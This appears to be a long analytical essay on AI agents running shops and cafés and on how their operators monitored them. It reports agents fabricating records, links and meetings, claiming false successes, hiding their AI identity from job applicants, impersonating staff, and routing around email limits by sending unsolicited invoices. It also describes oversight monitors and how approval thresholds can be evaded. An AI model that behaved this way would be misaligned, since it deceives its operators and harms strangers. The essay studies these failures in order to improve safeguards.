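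Sage could have avoided this uncertainty by having its own software post each approved message, using a password the agent never sees. The agent then couldn't use its official account without permission, and Sage would have a record of what strangers had received that didn't depend on the agent's own reports.

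## Who was watching, and how were mistakes noticed?

Outsiders could check DeepSeek-V3.2's inflated score because Sage publishes its agents' logs. Anyone can watch AI Village live or replay an earlier day. The shops had no such public record, so the operators' staff and whoever was reading the Slack channel had to spot mistakes there.

### More than anyone can watch

AI Village's first season ran for about two hours a day over 30 days, or about 60 hours. Tekofsky counts five simultaneous channels of footage, four showing the agents' computers and one showing the group chat, so one person would need up to 300 hours to watch everything. Sage used software to summarise the footage and looked for patterns in the summaries. By 2026, according to Kozobarich, 27 agents were running eight hours a day, producing 216 hours of new activity daily.

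Viewers used to point out mistakes through the chat, such as the address Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up for a donor. Since Sage closed the chat to the public, they have had to email an agent or contact the staff.

In August 2025 Andon Labs' staff could still follow almost every customer conversation on Slack, but not all the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to one another. Language models that Andon Labs calls "oversight agents" helped them by reporting misbehaviour as it happened. To save money, these models read the messages in short, overlapping stretches, so no stretch would contain both a promise and a breach of it hundreds of messages later. To catch such problems, the company periodically gave much longer sections of the logs to a more thorough model.

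Andon Labs also had each agent reflect on its goals and actions every day, and let it keep private notes that the company told it nobody else could see. Staff and the oversight models read the notes anyway, in case an agent revealed something it was hiding. None of the excerpts Andon Labs published comes from a private note. The trick may stop working because future models can learn about it from the company's public description.

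### Payments to an invented account

Anthropic mentions the made-up Venmo account in a single sentence and says only that the problem lasted "for a time". It does not explain who noticed or whether any customer lost money.

When an agent gives customers the wrong payment account, how quickly anyone notices depends partly on luck. If the account doesn't exist, the first payment fails and the customer complains. If it belongs to a stranger, the payment goes through and the customer believes they have paid, so the only sign of the mistake is that the money is missing from the shop's real account.

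In Latent Space's *Reality*, a host recalled seeing a security camera at the shop to check that customers paid by Venmo. A camera can show someone taking a drink without getting out their phone, but it can't show which account received the money.

### The shopkeeper in a blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius claimed to have discussed restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. During the night it said it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon, to sign its contract with Andon Labs. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

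Anthropic's employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry a delivery. Claudius became alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its email tool could not send real email, so the team probably never received them. This restriction protected strangers from Claudius's mistakes, but it would also have stopped Claudius from emailing security about a real break-in.

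Claudius then realised that it was April Fools' Day. In its notes, it recorded a meeting that never happened, in which security told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled employees and went back to normal. Anyone who later read only the notes would have concluded that security had looked into the matter and closed it.

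People noticed quickly because Claudius was saying these things directly to them. Noticing quickly did not help much, since Anthropic could not explain what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. Anthropic does not describe anyone pausing the agent during the episode.

The Cognitive Revolution's host read out, unchanged, an introduction by Claude Opus 4 that said the delusion lasted 36 hours. That is almost certainly too long. To last 36 hours and end by midnight at the close of 1 April, it would have had to start by noon on 31 March, but Claudius did not begin acting as a human until that night. The introduction also wrongly calls the blazer a shirt.

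### Overnight conversations

Claudius and Seymour Cash, the agent acting as chief executive, talked through the night with no customer involved. Anthropic reports that its staff sometimes woke up to find that the two had drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". In one message, Seymour celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes in which the business had gone from $0 to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents", although Anthropic's shops were in three cities on two continents. The length of time may also be wrong, since it comes from the same message.

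A model looking for harmful content might well have let this pass, because two agents congratulating each other is not harmful, though it does run up fees and clutter their memory. Ordinary software could catch it by counting the messages the agents exchange without hearing from a customer or placing an order, and pausing the agents at, say, 30. Anthropic instead used firmer prompts, which it says eventually dealt with the rambling.

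### The wrong record to beat

In spring 2026 AI Village's agents were trying to beat the previous year's charity total, which they believed was $232. On Friday 10 April, gemini-3-1-pro, in *AI Agents Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, asked developers for "exactly $27 more" by two o'clock that afternoon. The account belongs to the agent Gemini 3.1 Pro. The number of donors rose from five to six, the total reached $235, and the agent declared success in *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*

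The $235 came from the donation platforms' data. The $232 came from a page one agent had set up a year earlier, and the agents had not checked whether it was the whole amount. The title of Tekofsky's recap, which they could have checked, gave the total as $2,000.

On day 378 of the project, about four days after the victory post, Adam Binksmith told the agents that the real total was $1,984, more than eight times the record they thought they had beaten.

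The account of this correction on AI Digest is a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The error itself is well documented, since the summary reproduces a message from the agents' chat relaying Binksmith's correction, and gemini-3-1-pro later published the same total in the post *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* Only the day number and the claim that the agents had believed the error for weeks depend on Claude's wording.

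The agents accepted this correction immediately and raised their target to $2,000, but on another occasion they rejected one. Kozobarich describes how they made up a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it didn't exist, they interpreted this as gaslighting, because their logs recorded the search. An agent later wrote a history of the village that praised them for trusting "their collective experience over official pronouncements".

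### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

When an agent mistakes an unfinished job for a finished one, it usually writes in its notes that the job is done. Lichtenberg reported that Vendo had wrongly recorded *Fortune* orders as bought. Asking Vendo about those orders would have been little use, since it would probably have consulted the same notes.

Shortening the notes can make them less accurate. Kozobarich found that the conclusions tend to stay in while the doubts about them are left out. For example, "the link worked once, but I haven't tried it on a phone" might become "link verified", which gives the agent no reason to test the link again in the next session.

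When OpenAI's o3 got stuck creating a Twitter account, it proposed an invented username and password as placeholders. AI Village suspected that o3 would later forget that such details were fake, so it compared the village's agents and found that o3 often did this and the others did not.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's notes became more dramatic as they got shorter. It had listed some online discussions to avoid because the agents there were only talking to themselves. After condensing its memory, it was describing the list as a defence against "context collapse within the simulation". AI Village found the list's harmless origin by checking the earlier version of the file.

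Agents also claim successes they have not had. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent marketing emails for its online store and set up pages for it on Instagram and Google. A fan wrote in to say that none of this had happened. Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at mahjong when it had not matched a single pair of tiles.

In a more worrying example from Andon Labs, Lukas Petersson asked a vending agent running on gpt-oss-20b for its latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. The agent considered saying it didn't have the file, then decided to make up a link. "We cannot guarantee it's real," it reasoned. "But it's fine." It sent Petersson a Google Drive address and a summary saying that the wiring and fire suppression had passed and the worn cabinet hinges had been fixed. It also claimed to have emailed him the report and offered an "integrity statement".

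Only someone who opened the link, rather than just filing the summary, would have found the problem. Andon Labs writes that practically all the deception it has found is of this type, where an agent invents something to please the person asking. An operator that relies on its agent's reports should expect inventions too, because it is also asking the agent for something.

A second agent can help catch mistakes if it checks the evidence itself. When AI Village's viewers voted on whether o3 should keep leading a project, o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking. Sonnet 3.7 checked the votes and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3. But GPT-4.1 wrote inaccurate reports on other agents' activity, so a second agent's report needs checking too.

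The public has had to rely on self-reports from Luna, the AI at Andon Market. When someone on Hacker News asked for logs showing which decisions people had made and which the AI had made, the reply on Andon Market's website was Luna's description of its work. Luna wrote that it made most of its decisions without human input. Logs recorded automatically by the software would have let readers count those decisions.

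### Checking a ledger against a bank statement

A better check uses a record that the agent can't edit. For the charity appeal, the donation platforms supplied one. For a shop, it could be the bank statement. Suppose that Claudius's notes and the shop's statement for one week look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Claudius's notes | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | $1,000 | $1,000 |
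| Sales at the self-checkout | +$180 | +$180 |
| Special orders paid by Venmo | +$240 | +$150 |
| Metal cubes from a supplier | −$200 | −$200 |
| Drinks from a supplier | −$90 | No payment |
| Closing balance | $1,130 | $1,130 |

The closing balances match because two errors cancel out. Customers' payments are $90 short, and the shop has not paid for $90 of drinks that Claudius listed as bought. Comparing each line reveals both errors, which a check of the closing balances alone would miss.

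The bank statement does not explain either difference. Three customers with $30 orders might not have paid, or might have sent the money to the wrong account. Their Venmo receipts would show which. The drinks supplier might send a bill later, or Claudius might never have placed the order. A person can find out by asking the supplier. The statement also leaves out promises, such as the Happy Hour credits, until the shop spends money on them.

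This comparison takes a few minutes for a small shop, and software could do most of it every night. Anthropic does not say whether anyone was making it while customers had the wrong Venmo details.

### How often staff stepped in

Andon Labs' safety report contains eight numbered examples from its vending machines, plus the MacBook impersonation. The examples include terrible deals, invented staff and documents, and agents working themselves into a panic. The company had not seen any agent try to collect customers' sensitive information. It acknowledges "regular intervention" by its staff but does not say how often they intervened.

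A few selected examples cannot show how often attempts to trick the agents succeeded, or how many of the successes anybody caught. Even two attempts per working day would make about 40 a month at a single site. A count of the attempts and their outcomes would show how independent the agents were.

The published incidents do at least give some idea of who caught what:

| Incident | Who noticed | When |
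|---|---|---|
| Email to MIT about algorithms | A human reviewer | Before the email went out |
| MacBooks for $5 | Not published | Before anyone placed an order |
| Onion contract | An Anthropic employee | Before the agents made the deal |
| Invented shopping-cart script | A founder of Andon Labs | While questioning the agent |
| Happy Hour credits | Someone who questioned the sale | After the agent had agreed to deals |
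| Claudius's claim to be a person | Staff of both companies | During the episode |
| Overnight conversations | Staff | The next morning |
| Invented Venmo account | Not published | After customers had the wrong details |
| $232 benchmark | Adam Binksmith | After weeks |
| Thank-you emails | Recipients | After delivery |

When the operators say who noticed a mistake, it was a person. Andon Labs does not say whether its oversight models found any of its examples. The models may have found some, or staff may have noticed first because they were already in the conversation. The table can't include mistakes that nobody noticed, and those are more likely to have happened when no person was watching.

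### Noticing in time

The reviewer could stop the email to MIT because the software held it until a person had looked at it. Andon Labs' oversight agents reported problems in real time, but the company does not say they could pause a shop agent. An alert would therefore prevent harm only if a person read it and acted in time.

During the refund crisis at one of Andon Labs' shops, the chief executive agent complained that staff had not responded for more than 30 minutes. A response that slow would have come too late to stop the email to Rob Pike, which went out six minutes after Claude Opus 4.5 announced that it had found the address.

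An operator can give people more time to stop a mistake by delaying the agent's actions. If the software held outgoing emails for an hour, a person who responded after 30 minutes could still cancel one. Customers would not put up with an hour's delay in a chat, but most snack orders and emails to strangers can wait that long.

Logs and replays help people find out what went wrong, as when Willison traced the source of the email Pike received. But finding the cause prevents another incident only if the operator then changes something, and reprimanding the agent may not be enough. PYMNTS reports that Mona, the café's agent, signed emails to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department with the name of an Andon Labs employee. After being told to stop, it used another colleague's name.

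## What changed when agents received a lease, a card and employees?

Andon Labs put Luna in charge of a store in San Francisco and Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Both agents could hire people, unlike Claudius, which had once offered a colleague a job it had no power to fill. Luna and Mona also dealt directly with suppliers and public authorities, so their mistakes affected people with no connection to the AI industry.

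### What the agents did without asking

Andon Labs gave Luna a few tasks before the store opened, such as ordering stock and hiring someone to run it day to day. After that, the company's staff tried not to intervene. NBC News reports that Luna haggled with suppliers and bought the store's internet service from AT&T. Luna also interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, which summarises the company's launch announcement. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) adds that Luna set the opening hours, commissioned a muralist and runs the store through security cameras, email, a phone line and its card. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how the people Luna hired greet customers and restock the shelves.

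Mona had a similar range of duties. According to Business Today, it found a coffee bean supplier, set menu prices, managed the accounts and applied for food permits. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

Both agents could turn to people for help. In its post on Andon Market's website, Luna wrote that it asked "the Board", its name for its contacts at the company, when a tool broke, it lacked an ability or it was unsure about strategy. By its own account, it approved orders and changes to staff schedules without asking anyone, so it had to judge when to involve a person. This works less well for a rule the agent has forgotten than for an obvious problem such as a broken checkout, because the agent has no reason to ask about the rule.

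The store's workers have a stronger protection, which does not depend on Luna noticing a problem. Andon Labs is their legal employer, so they have the same rights as other employees, and the company guarantees their pay. That guarantee would protect someone Luna forgot to schedule if it covers a set number of hours, but not if it covers only an hourly rate.

Guaranteed pay can still be unfair. Barmann links to an SFist story from April whose headline said that Luna was paying female employees less. The store had only about three employees, so differences in duties or experience could explain a gap. But TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder, says Luna negotiated wages, and a person who approved offers one at a time might not notice a gap without comparing them.

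### Eggs, napkins and empty shifts

Luna failed to schedule anyone for the store's second day, according to Moneywise. The JOAI, a news digest, describes a three-day staffing gap, after which Luna apologised to the staff. The two reports may describe the same mistake or different ones. Either way, ordinary scheduling software could have prevented it by warning someone whenever the store was due to open with nobody on shift.

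In Stockholm, Mona's orders were the bigger problem. In its first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. According to Andon Labs' account, which Willison quotes, the baristas said they couldn't cook them, and Mona suggested the high-speed oven. They replied that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches.

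The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame". The collection included 3,000 nitrile gloves, nine litres of coconut milk and 6,000 napkins. By November the café was getting fewer than ten purchases on most days. At ten a day, with one napkin each, the napkins would last:

6,000 ÷ 10 = 600 days

None of these orders would have alarmed someone at Andon Labs who saw only a list of groceries. Cafés buy eggs, and 120 is not many for a place that serves breakfast. The baristas were better placed to judge because they knew what the kitchen contained and how quickly supplies ran out. Mona could have sent them each draft order and waited for one of them to approve it. Checking the orders would have added to their work, but less than finding somewhere to store 6,000 napkins.

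The unwanted goods mostly cost Andon Labs money, but Mona also took up the suppliers' time when it tried to correct its mistakes. It often sent them several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. A supplier has to take the first such email seriously, because it could be about spoiled food or a missed delivery. After several about minor problems, the supplier may respond more slowly, even to a real emergency.

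Mona also applied to the Swedish police for an outdoor seating permit. It could do so because their online service didn't require BankID, the electronic identification that most Swedes use. The application included a sketch of the site that Mona had generated without having seen the street. The police sent it back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit.

A BankID requirement would have restricted Mona's access, even though nobody designed it to contain AI agents. A person would have had to log in for Mona, and might have looked at the sketch. The police did catch the error in their review, but an official had to spend time on a check that Andon Labs could easily have done from inside the café.

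### An employer that did not introduce itself

Luna chose not to tell job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. This makes sense as a recruiting tactic, but it is wrong because the candidates most likely to withdraw were the ones with the strongest reason to want to know.

Answering honestly when a candidate asks would not have solved the problem, because few people applying for a job in a gift shop think to ask whether the manager is human. Those who took a job would soon find out, but they might already have turned down other offers. Applicants whom Luna rejected might never learn that an AI had assessed them.

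Andon Labs could easily have taken this choice away from Luna. As the legal employer, it could have required Luna to say that it was an AI in every job listing and at the start of every phone interview, and checked the listing before it went online. Some applicants would have dropped out, and the company would have learned how many people are willing to work for an AI, which an experiment like this should surely measure.

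The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the store's early weeks as an incident in its database of harm involving AI. The entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), draws on press reports that Luna made false statements, monitored employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. The database's classifications deserve some caution. In another entry, *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), the AI-generated summary says that no direct harm has yet occurred, but the explanation below it says that the café has directly led to violations of labour rights.

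The concern about cameras holds however the database classifies it. Many shops have security cameras, but usually nobody studies the footage unless something goes missing. An agent with access to the cameras can check on staff far more often than a human manager would and keep a written record of what it sees. Andon Labs could have let Luna view the footage only for a stated purpose, such as investigating a theft, and had the software log each viewing.

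### Seventeen late arrivals

In April, Luna wrote that it could "technically" fire employees but wouldn't do so lightly, and that it would first work with anyone who was performing badly. According to TechFeed, Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before hiring the worker it later dismissed. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.

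The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one day when nobody else was working, the store opened 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. By then the handbook was no longer in its memory. If any three of those six fell within the same 30 days, they would have required a written warning.

Barmann recounts that the worker asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed, then withdrew its approval, but the worker bought them anyway. When the worker announced another trip to the shops, Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to look after the store.

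Eventually a member of Andon Labs' staff asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first proposed a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after further prompting. The staff member had also told Luna that the worker had already received warnings. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes Luna as then recommending that the company "part ways" with the worker.

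People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) adds that Luna had thought it best to deliver the news in a conversation, so a person had to do it. After months of patience, Luna moved quickly to find a replacement, recommending a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first scheduled interview.

The reports disagree about the earlier warnings, which partly determine whether the dismissal was fair. Stan and Ynetnews describe months of escalating warnings and extra training. But LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), relaying figures from *TIME* magazine, says that Luna answered "no worries" all 27 times an employee came in late. If that count covers the same period, ten of the 27 late arrivals were by employees other than the one dismissed.

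Both accounts could be true if Luna was casual on the day and stricter in a later message. But an employee who hears "no worries" 17 times could reasonably believe that the lateness was excused, and the handbook's penalties applied only to unexcused lateness. Luna first recommended a written warning, which was the handbook's penalty for someone who had not yet received one. If the earlier warnings that the staff member told Luna about were formal, dismissal was the next step, but if they were friendly reminders, Luna's first recommendation was better.

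It is also unclear which model recommended dismissal. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8, while Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran the store when it opened. If Andon Labs changed models during those months, the model that excused the lateness may not have been the one that recommended dismissal.

Luna had security cameras in the store throughout, but a time clock would have made lateness easier to track. The software could have compared each arrival with the schedule, counted the late ones and sent Luna the relevant page of the handbook after the third. The worker would then have received a clear warning within weeks, with a chance to improve.

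### How many people made the decision?

Petersson told *Fortune* that Andon Labs' businesses have no human "decision-makers", even though people do the physical work. In its Y Combinator profile, the company also promises organisations without humans in the loop. In the dismissal, however, people raised the question, told Luna about earlier warnings, prompted it again after its first answer, reviewed its recommendation and gave the worker the news. Without their involvement, the worker would probably have kept the job for some time.

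Andon Labs called the dismissal the first by an AI boss, as far as it knew, but admitted in the same announcement that it "had to remind her to act". The company's slogan is closer to the truth about napkins, which Mona bought on its own initiative, than about people's jobs. That difference is to the company's credit, since a wrongful dismissal does much more harm than an unneeded napkin.

*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, *TIME*, 2026) presents the episode as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. It is also a glimpse of how an operator can steer one. When the operator asks whether somebody is "really the right fit", the answer it wants is fairly clear, and Claudius had often gone along with whoever was asking. Luna may have judged the case on its merits or worked out what Andon Labs wanted.

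Andon Labs tested the decision by replaying the scenario with other models. The most advanced models made the same decision, while weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replay kept the original question, it could show only that other models also agree to dismissal when their operator raises the idea. To measure the effect of the wording, the company could ask the same question about a punctual employee, or give each model the attendance record and ask only what the handbook requires.

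The wording also weakened the human review, because the company was checking a recommendation that agreed with its own earlier suggestion that the worker might not fit. A reviewer who had not taken part in the earlier conversation and who heard the worker's side before seeing Luna's answer would have been a better check on both Luna and Andon Labs.

Petersson thinks agents are too lenient now but may become dangerously ruthless. He told reporters that a human manager would have fired the worker much earlier, and that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless in following goals. This one case supports the first statement. It has little bearing on the second, because Luna had plenty of reason to act and still needed prompting.

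### Two businesses still open, and still losing money

Luna told a local television station in April that it could make a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna missed the target, and by mid-August the balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186. The full title of the OECD's entry *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) attributes financial losses to the dismissal, but the store had been losing money for months before anyone was fired.

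Luna had also written in April that curiosity about an AI shopkeeper would bring people in once but would not sustain a three-year lease. By September an SFGATE reporter found no customers in the store, according to the headline that Slashdot carried. The café's business also declined. Daily Sabah reported more than $5,700 in sales by early May, or roughly $300 a day since the opening. By November the café had fewer than ten purchases a day, which would have brought in less than $100 at $10 each.

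Neither business had closed by the latest reports, from November for the café and 2 December for the store. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows a tablet on the store's counter that names Claude Fable 5.2 as the model behind Luna. A button on the screen reads "$26,247.21", with no explanation. If this is the bank balance, the store has lost about another $35,000 since August, more than $9,000 a month. It could just as well be total sales, in which case the bank balance is unknown.

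### Who had agreed to this?

Willison found the stories about Mona's eggs and napkins amusing, but he wants a person to approve an agent's outbound actions when they affect others. He considered the sketch and the supplier emails much worse than the thank-you email that had angered Rob Pike, because a supplier has to sort out the order, while Pike could ignore the email.

Andon Labs argues that AI managers are probably coming anyway, so it is better to find their faults in one store than in thousands. Its launch announcement presented the store as a way to document failures and build safeguards for AI employers. When Andon Labs announced the dismissal, it called Luna a preview of a relationship between AIs and people that might become very common, and said it wanted that future to be happy for humans.

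The experiments did uncover problems that a simulation could easily have missed. It would have taken an unusually thoughtful designer to include an attendance policy that the agent writes, loses and needs months later, or a candidate who might withdraw on learning who was hiring. But the people affected had not all made the same choice:

| Person or body | What happened | Had they agreed to take part? |
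|---|---|---|
| Andon Labs | Losses and unwanted stock | Yes |
| Store and café staff | Missing shifts, cameras at the store, messages at night at the café | They accepted the jobs, perhaps after applying without knowing about the AI |
| The dismissed worker | Lost the job | Accepted the job, with ordinary legal protection |
| Applicants whom Luna did not tell | Spent time on interviews with an AI | No |
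| The café's suppliers | Repeated urgent corrections | They agreed to sell goods, not to join an experiment |
| Swedish police | Reviewed an invented sketch | No |

Employees could accept the job without welcoming the experiment. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), a Ukrainian article that also relays *TIME*'s reporting, quotes a worker at the store who finds the arrangement sickening but needs the job. Pirate Wires spoke to an employee who called it "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". Both had a contract and a company to complain to, and both could leave, though leaving is harder for someone who needs the money.

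The police and the suppliers had no such arrangement with Andon Labs. In *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, lukaspetersson explains that the company wanted to see what would happen if it moved its experiment to Sweden and added "European bureaucracy". The officials who handled Mona's applications, including the police, were therefore part of the test without having been asked.

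The harm to officials and suppliers was probably small. Officials also return incomplete applications from human café owners, and selling 6,000 napkins to a tiny café gave the supplier some compensation for dealing with the emails that followed. But if every new business run by an AI relied on officials to find the mistakes in its applications, the extra work would no longer be small, and the public would pay for it.

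Andon Labs' argument is a good reason to run the café, but a weaker reason to send everything Mona writes without review. If someone had checked the sketch first, the company would still have learned that its agent draws streets it has never seen, but not how the police would respond or whether Mona could fix the application by itself. Those things are worth knowing, but the company could have learned them by working with an authority that had agreed to take part, or by having its own staff play the official.

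Reading every message would take a lot of staff time and defeat the purpose of testing a business that runs without people. A narrower rule would address most of Willison's objections. A person could approve anything addressed to a public authority, while the software held ordinary orders for a few hours before sending them. Mona could then have cancelled many mistaken orders before suppliers saw them, and there would have been fewer emergencies.

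Sage eventually added an approval step of this kind to AI Village, after its agents had annoyed strangers. The reports on the café up to November describe no similar change.

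## Which safeguards would fail for more capable agents?

Visitors to the café in Stockholm could see Mona's mistaken purchases, such as excess napkins, on a shelf. A more capable agent would make fewer of these mistakes, but its remaining mistakes might be much harder to see. To help predict whether a safeguard would still work, we can ask whether it would hold if the agent were more skilled, tried to avoid it, or took a hundred times as many actions.

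A safeguard can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the couple on holiday have taken their car keys and asked the house-sitter to phone before hiring a plumber. A house-sitter who can start a car without a key may be too polite to do it. One who badly wants to drive will search the drawers for a spare. And if the couple owned a hundred houses, they would get so many calls that they might start saying yes without listening.

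### What agents can do now

Agents have become much better at paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects, and the best agent matched or beat a professional's work on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

AI agents still struggle to run a business. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 real online businesses that AI models started, all of which lost money. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon ran five each, and every business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Astra did best, with an average loss of $89, but sold nothing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

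People are giving agents access to money anyway. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Andon Labs can ask an employee to review Luna's larger orders, but customers must do much of the checking for a consumer product, and they may have bought it to avoid that work.

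### Fifty invoices from an agent with $300

A trial with seven agents showed that a small budget does little to restrain an agent that has other tools. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each agent got $300, an unlocked computer, 72 hours and the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now." In Bottleneck Labs' earlier run, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, one agent got $350 and a day to promote an existing phone app. It spent about $100 and brought in no revenue.

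One of the seven, named Quinn, ran on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and offered to audit the code of public software projects. It emailed the projects' owners until it hit its email service's sending limit. It then paid for a second service, which temporarily blocked it after another 113 emails. Quinn next turned to Stripe, its payment company, because Stripe emails invoices to customers itself. It sent 50 invoices of $49 to $599 to people who had ordered nothing. The invoices totaled $12,350, about 41 times Quinn's budget.

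Quinn asked itself whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but decided it was "a legitimate sales action". An agent running on Grok 4.5 also switched to invoices after reaching its email limit, though these totaled only $81. That agent had collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from the forum Hacker News, and one job seeker complained publicly about getting about three emails a day.

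Bottleneck Labs' staff learned about the spam from its recipients, then stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. All seven agents together had spent only about $360 of their $2,100. A tighter spending cap would not have stopped Quinn from asking strangers for money, because a cap limits only outgoing payments.

Quinn showed no sign of wanting to escape control, but it treated the email limit as a delivery problem and found a way around it. An agent that only wants to sell can get around a safeguard in the same way as one that resents supervision, so the second question applies to both.

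Andon Labs gave its 15 businesses a rule against unsolicited messages to possible customers, and Faisal mentions no spam from them. The rule may have helped, but those businesses also ran on different models.

### Protections nobody designed

The harm in these experiments was limited partly because the agents were not very capable. Agents in AI Village often invented email addresses, which protected strangers from their emails until a newer model looked up Rob Pike's real address.

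Sign-up forms have also kept agents off many websites, partly because some agents were too scrupulous to complete them. In Andon Labs' trial of 15 businesses, Fable refused to enter a false birth date, and Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Gemini 4 Neon twice made up a birth date and carried on, so the same forms that restrained the more honest agents did not stop it. Lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle too, since Bottleneck Labs could equip its agents with browsing tools that it describes as "captcha-proof".

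Idleness also acted as a safeguard. Almost every agent in Bottleneck Labs' trial chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, one of them for more than 40 hours straight. The seven agents still sent 2,797 emails and ran up about $2,800 in model fees. At roughly a dollar per email, most spam would be unprofitable, but fees can fall quickly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol achieved 93% of GPT-6 Astra's score in a simulated business for about an eighth of the cost.

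An agent's poor business sense also keeps its budget small. *Vending-Bench* (2025), the paper that introduced Andon Labs' simulated shop, notes that acquiring capital has "dual-use potential", meaning it can serve harmful as well as useful purposes. In the current version of the simulation, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of $15,515 in a simulated year. If an operator gives such an agent $500 and lets it keep its takings, the $500 limits only its first few purchases. The operator would need a spending limit at the bank that doesn't rise with the agent's earnings.

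### Three minutes per purchase

Human approval takes time, and the time grows with the number of requests. Suppose that a reviewer needs three minutes to check a purchase properly:

20 purchases × 3 minutes = 60 minutes, or 1 hour

2,000 purchases × 3 minutes = 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours

One person can check 20 purchases in a morning. Checking 2,000 a day would take 13 people working eight-hour shifts. One person working alone would have about 14 seconds for each purchase, which is enough time to read the price but not to ask the baristas whether the kitchen has a stove.

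Real agents already work too fast for one person to check everything they do. Bottleneck Labs counted 27,053 tool calls in its three-day trial. Most were probably harmless, but checking the emails alone, at three minutes each, would have taken about 140 hours, almost twice as long as the trial.

An operator could check a random sample instead. If a reviewer looked at 5% of outgoing messages, the chance of seeing at least one of Quinn's 50 invoices would be:

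1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If a reviewer sees a random 5% of messages, there is about an even chance that 13 invoices would go out before the reviewer saw one. Sampling would also miss a single disastrous message 95% of the time.

Another approach is to approve categories of action. A person could approve a coffee supplier and a monthly limit once, and the software would allow any order from that supplier within the limit. The reviewer would make one decision instead of hundreds, and could spend more than three minutes on it. The agent might still order too much coffee, but only up to the monthly limit.

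Requiring approval only above a certain price also saves time, but an agent can avoid approval by splitting a $900 order into three orders of $300. It might do so innocently, because the smaller orders go through faster without waiting for a person. Software can catch this by adding up recent orders from the same supplier.

### A simulated year of selling snacks

Much of the evidence on agents that are good at business and willing to cheat comes from Vending-Bench. Andon Labs built the first version to test whether a model could stay on task for a long time. Each step, such as ordering drinks or setting a price, is simple, but the models often performed worse as the number of steps grew.

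Andon Labs' second version gives a model $500 and a vending machine in an imaginary San Francisco. The model searches for suppliers, emails them to haggle and order, and moves goods from storage to the machine. Simulated customers buy more or less depending on price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

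The system prompt tells the model to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its final bank balance and says that nothing else counts. A human employee given these instructions would probably assume that they excluded fraud. The simulation measures, among other things, whether a model makes the same assumption.

In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each gets its own score.

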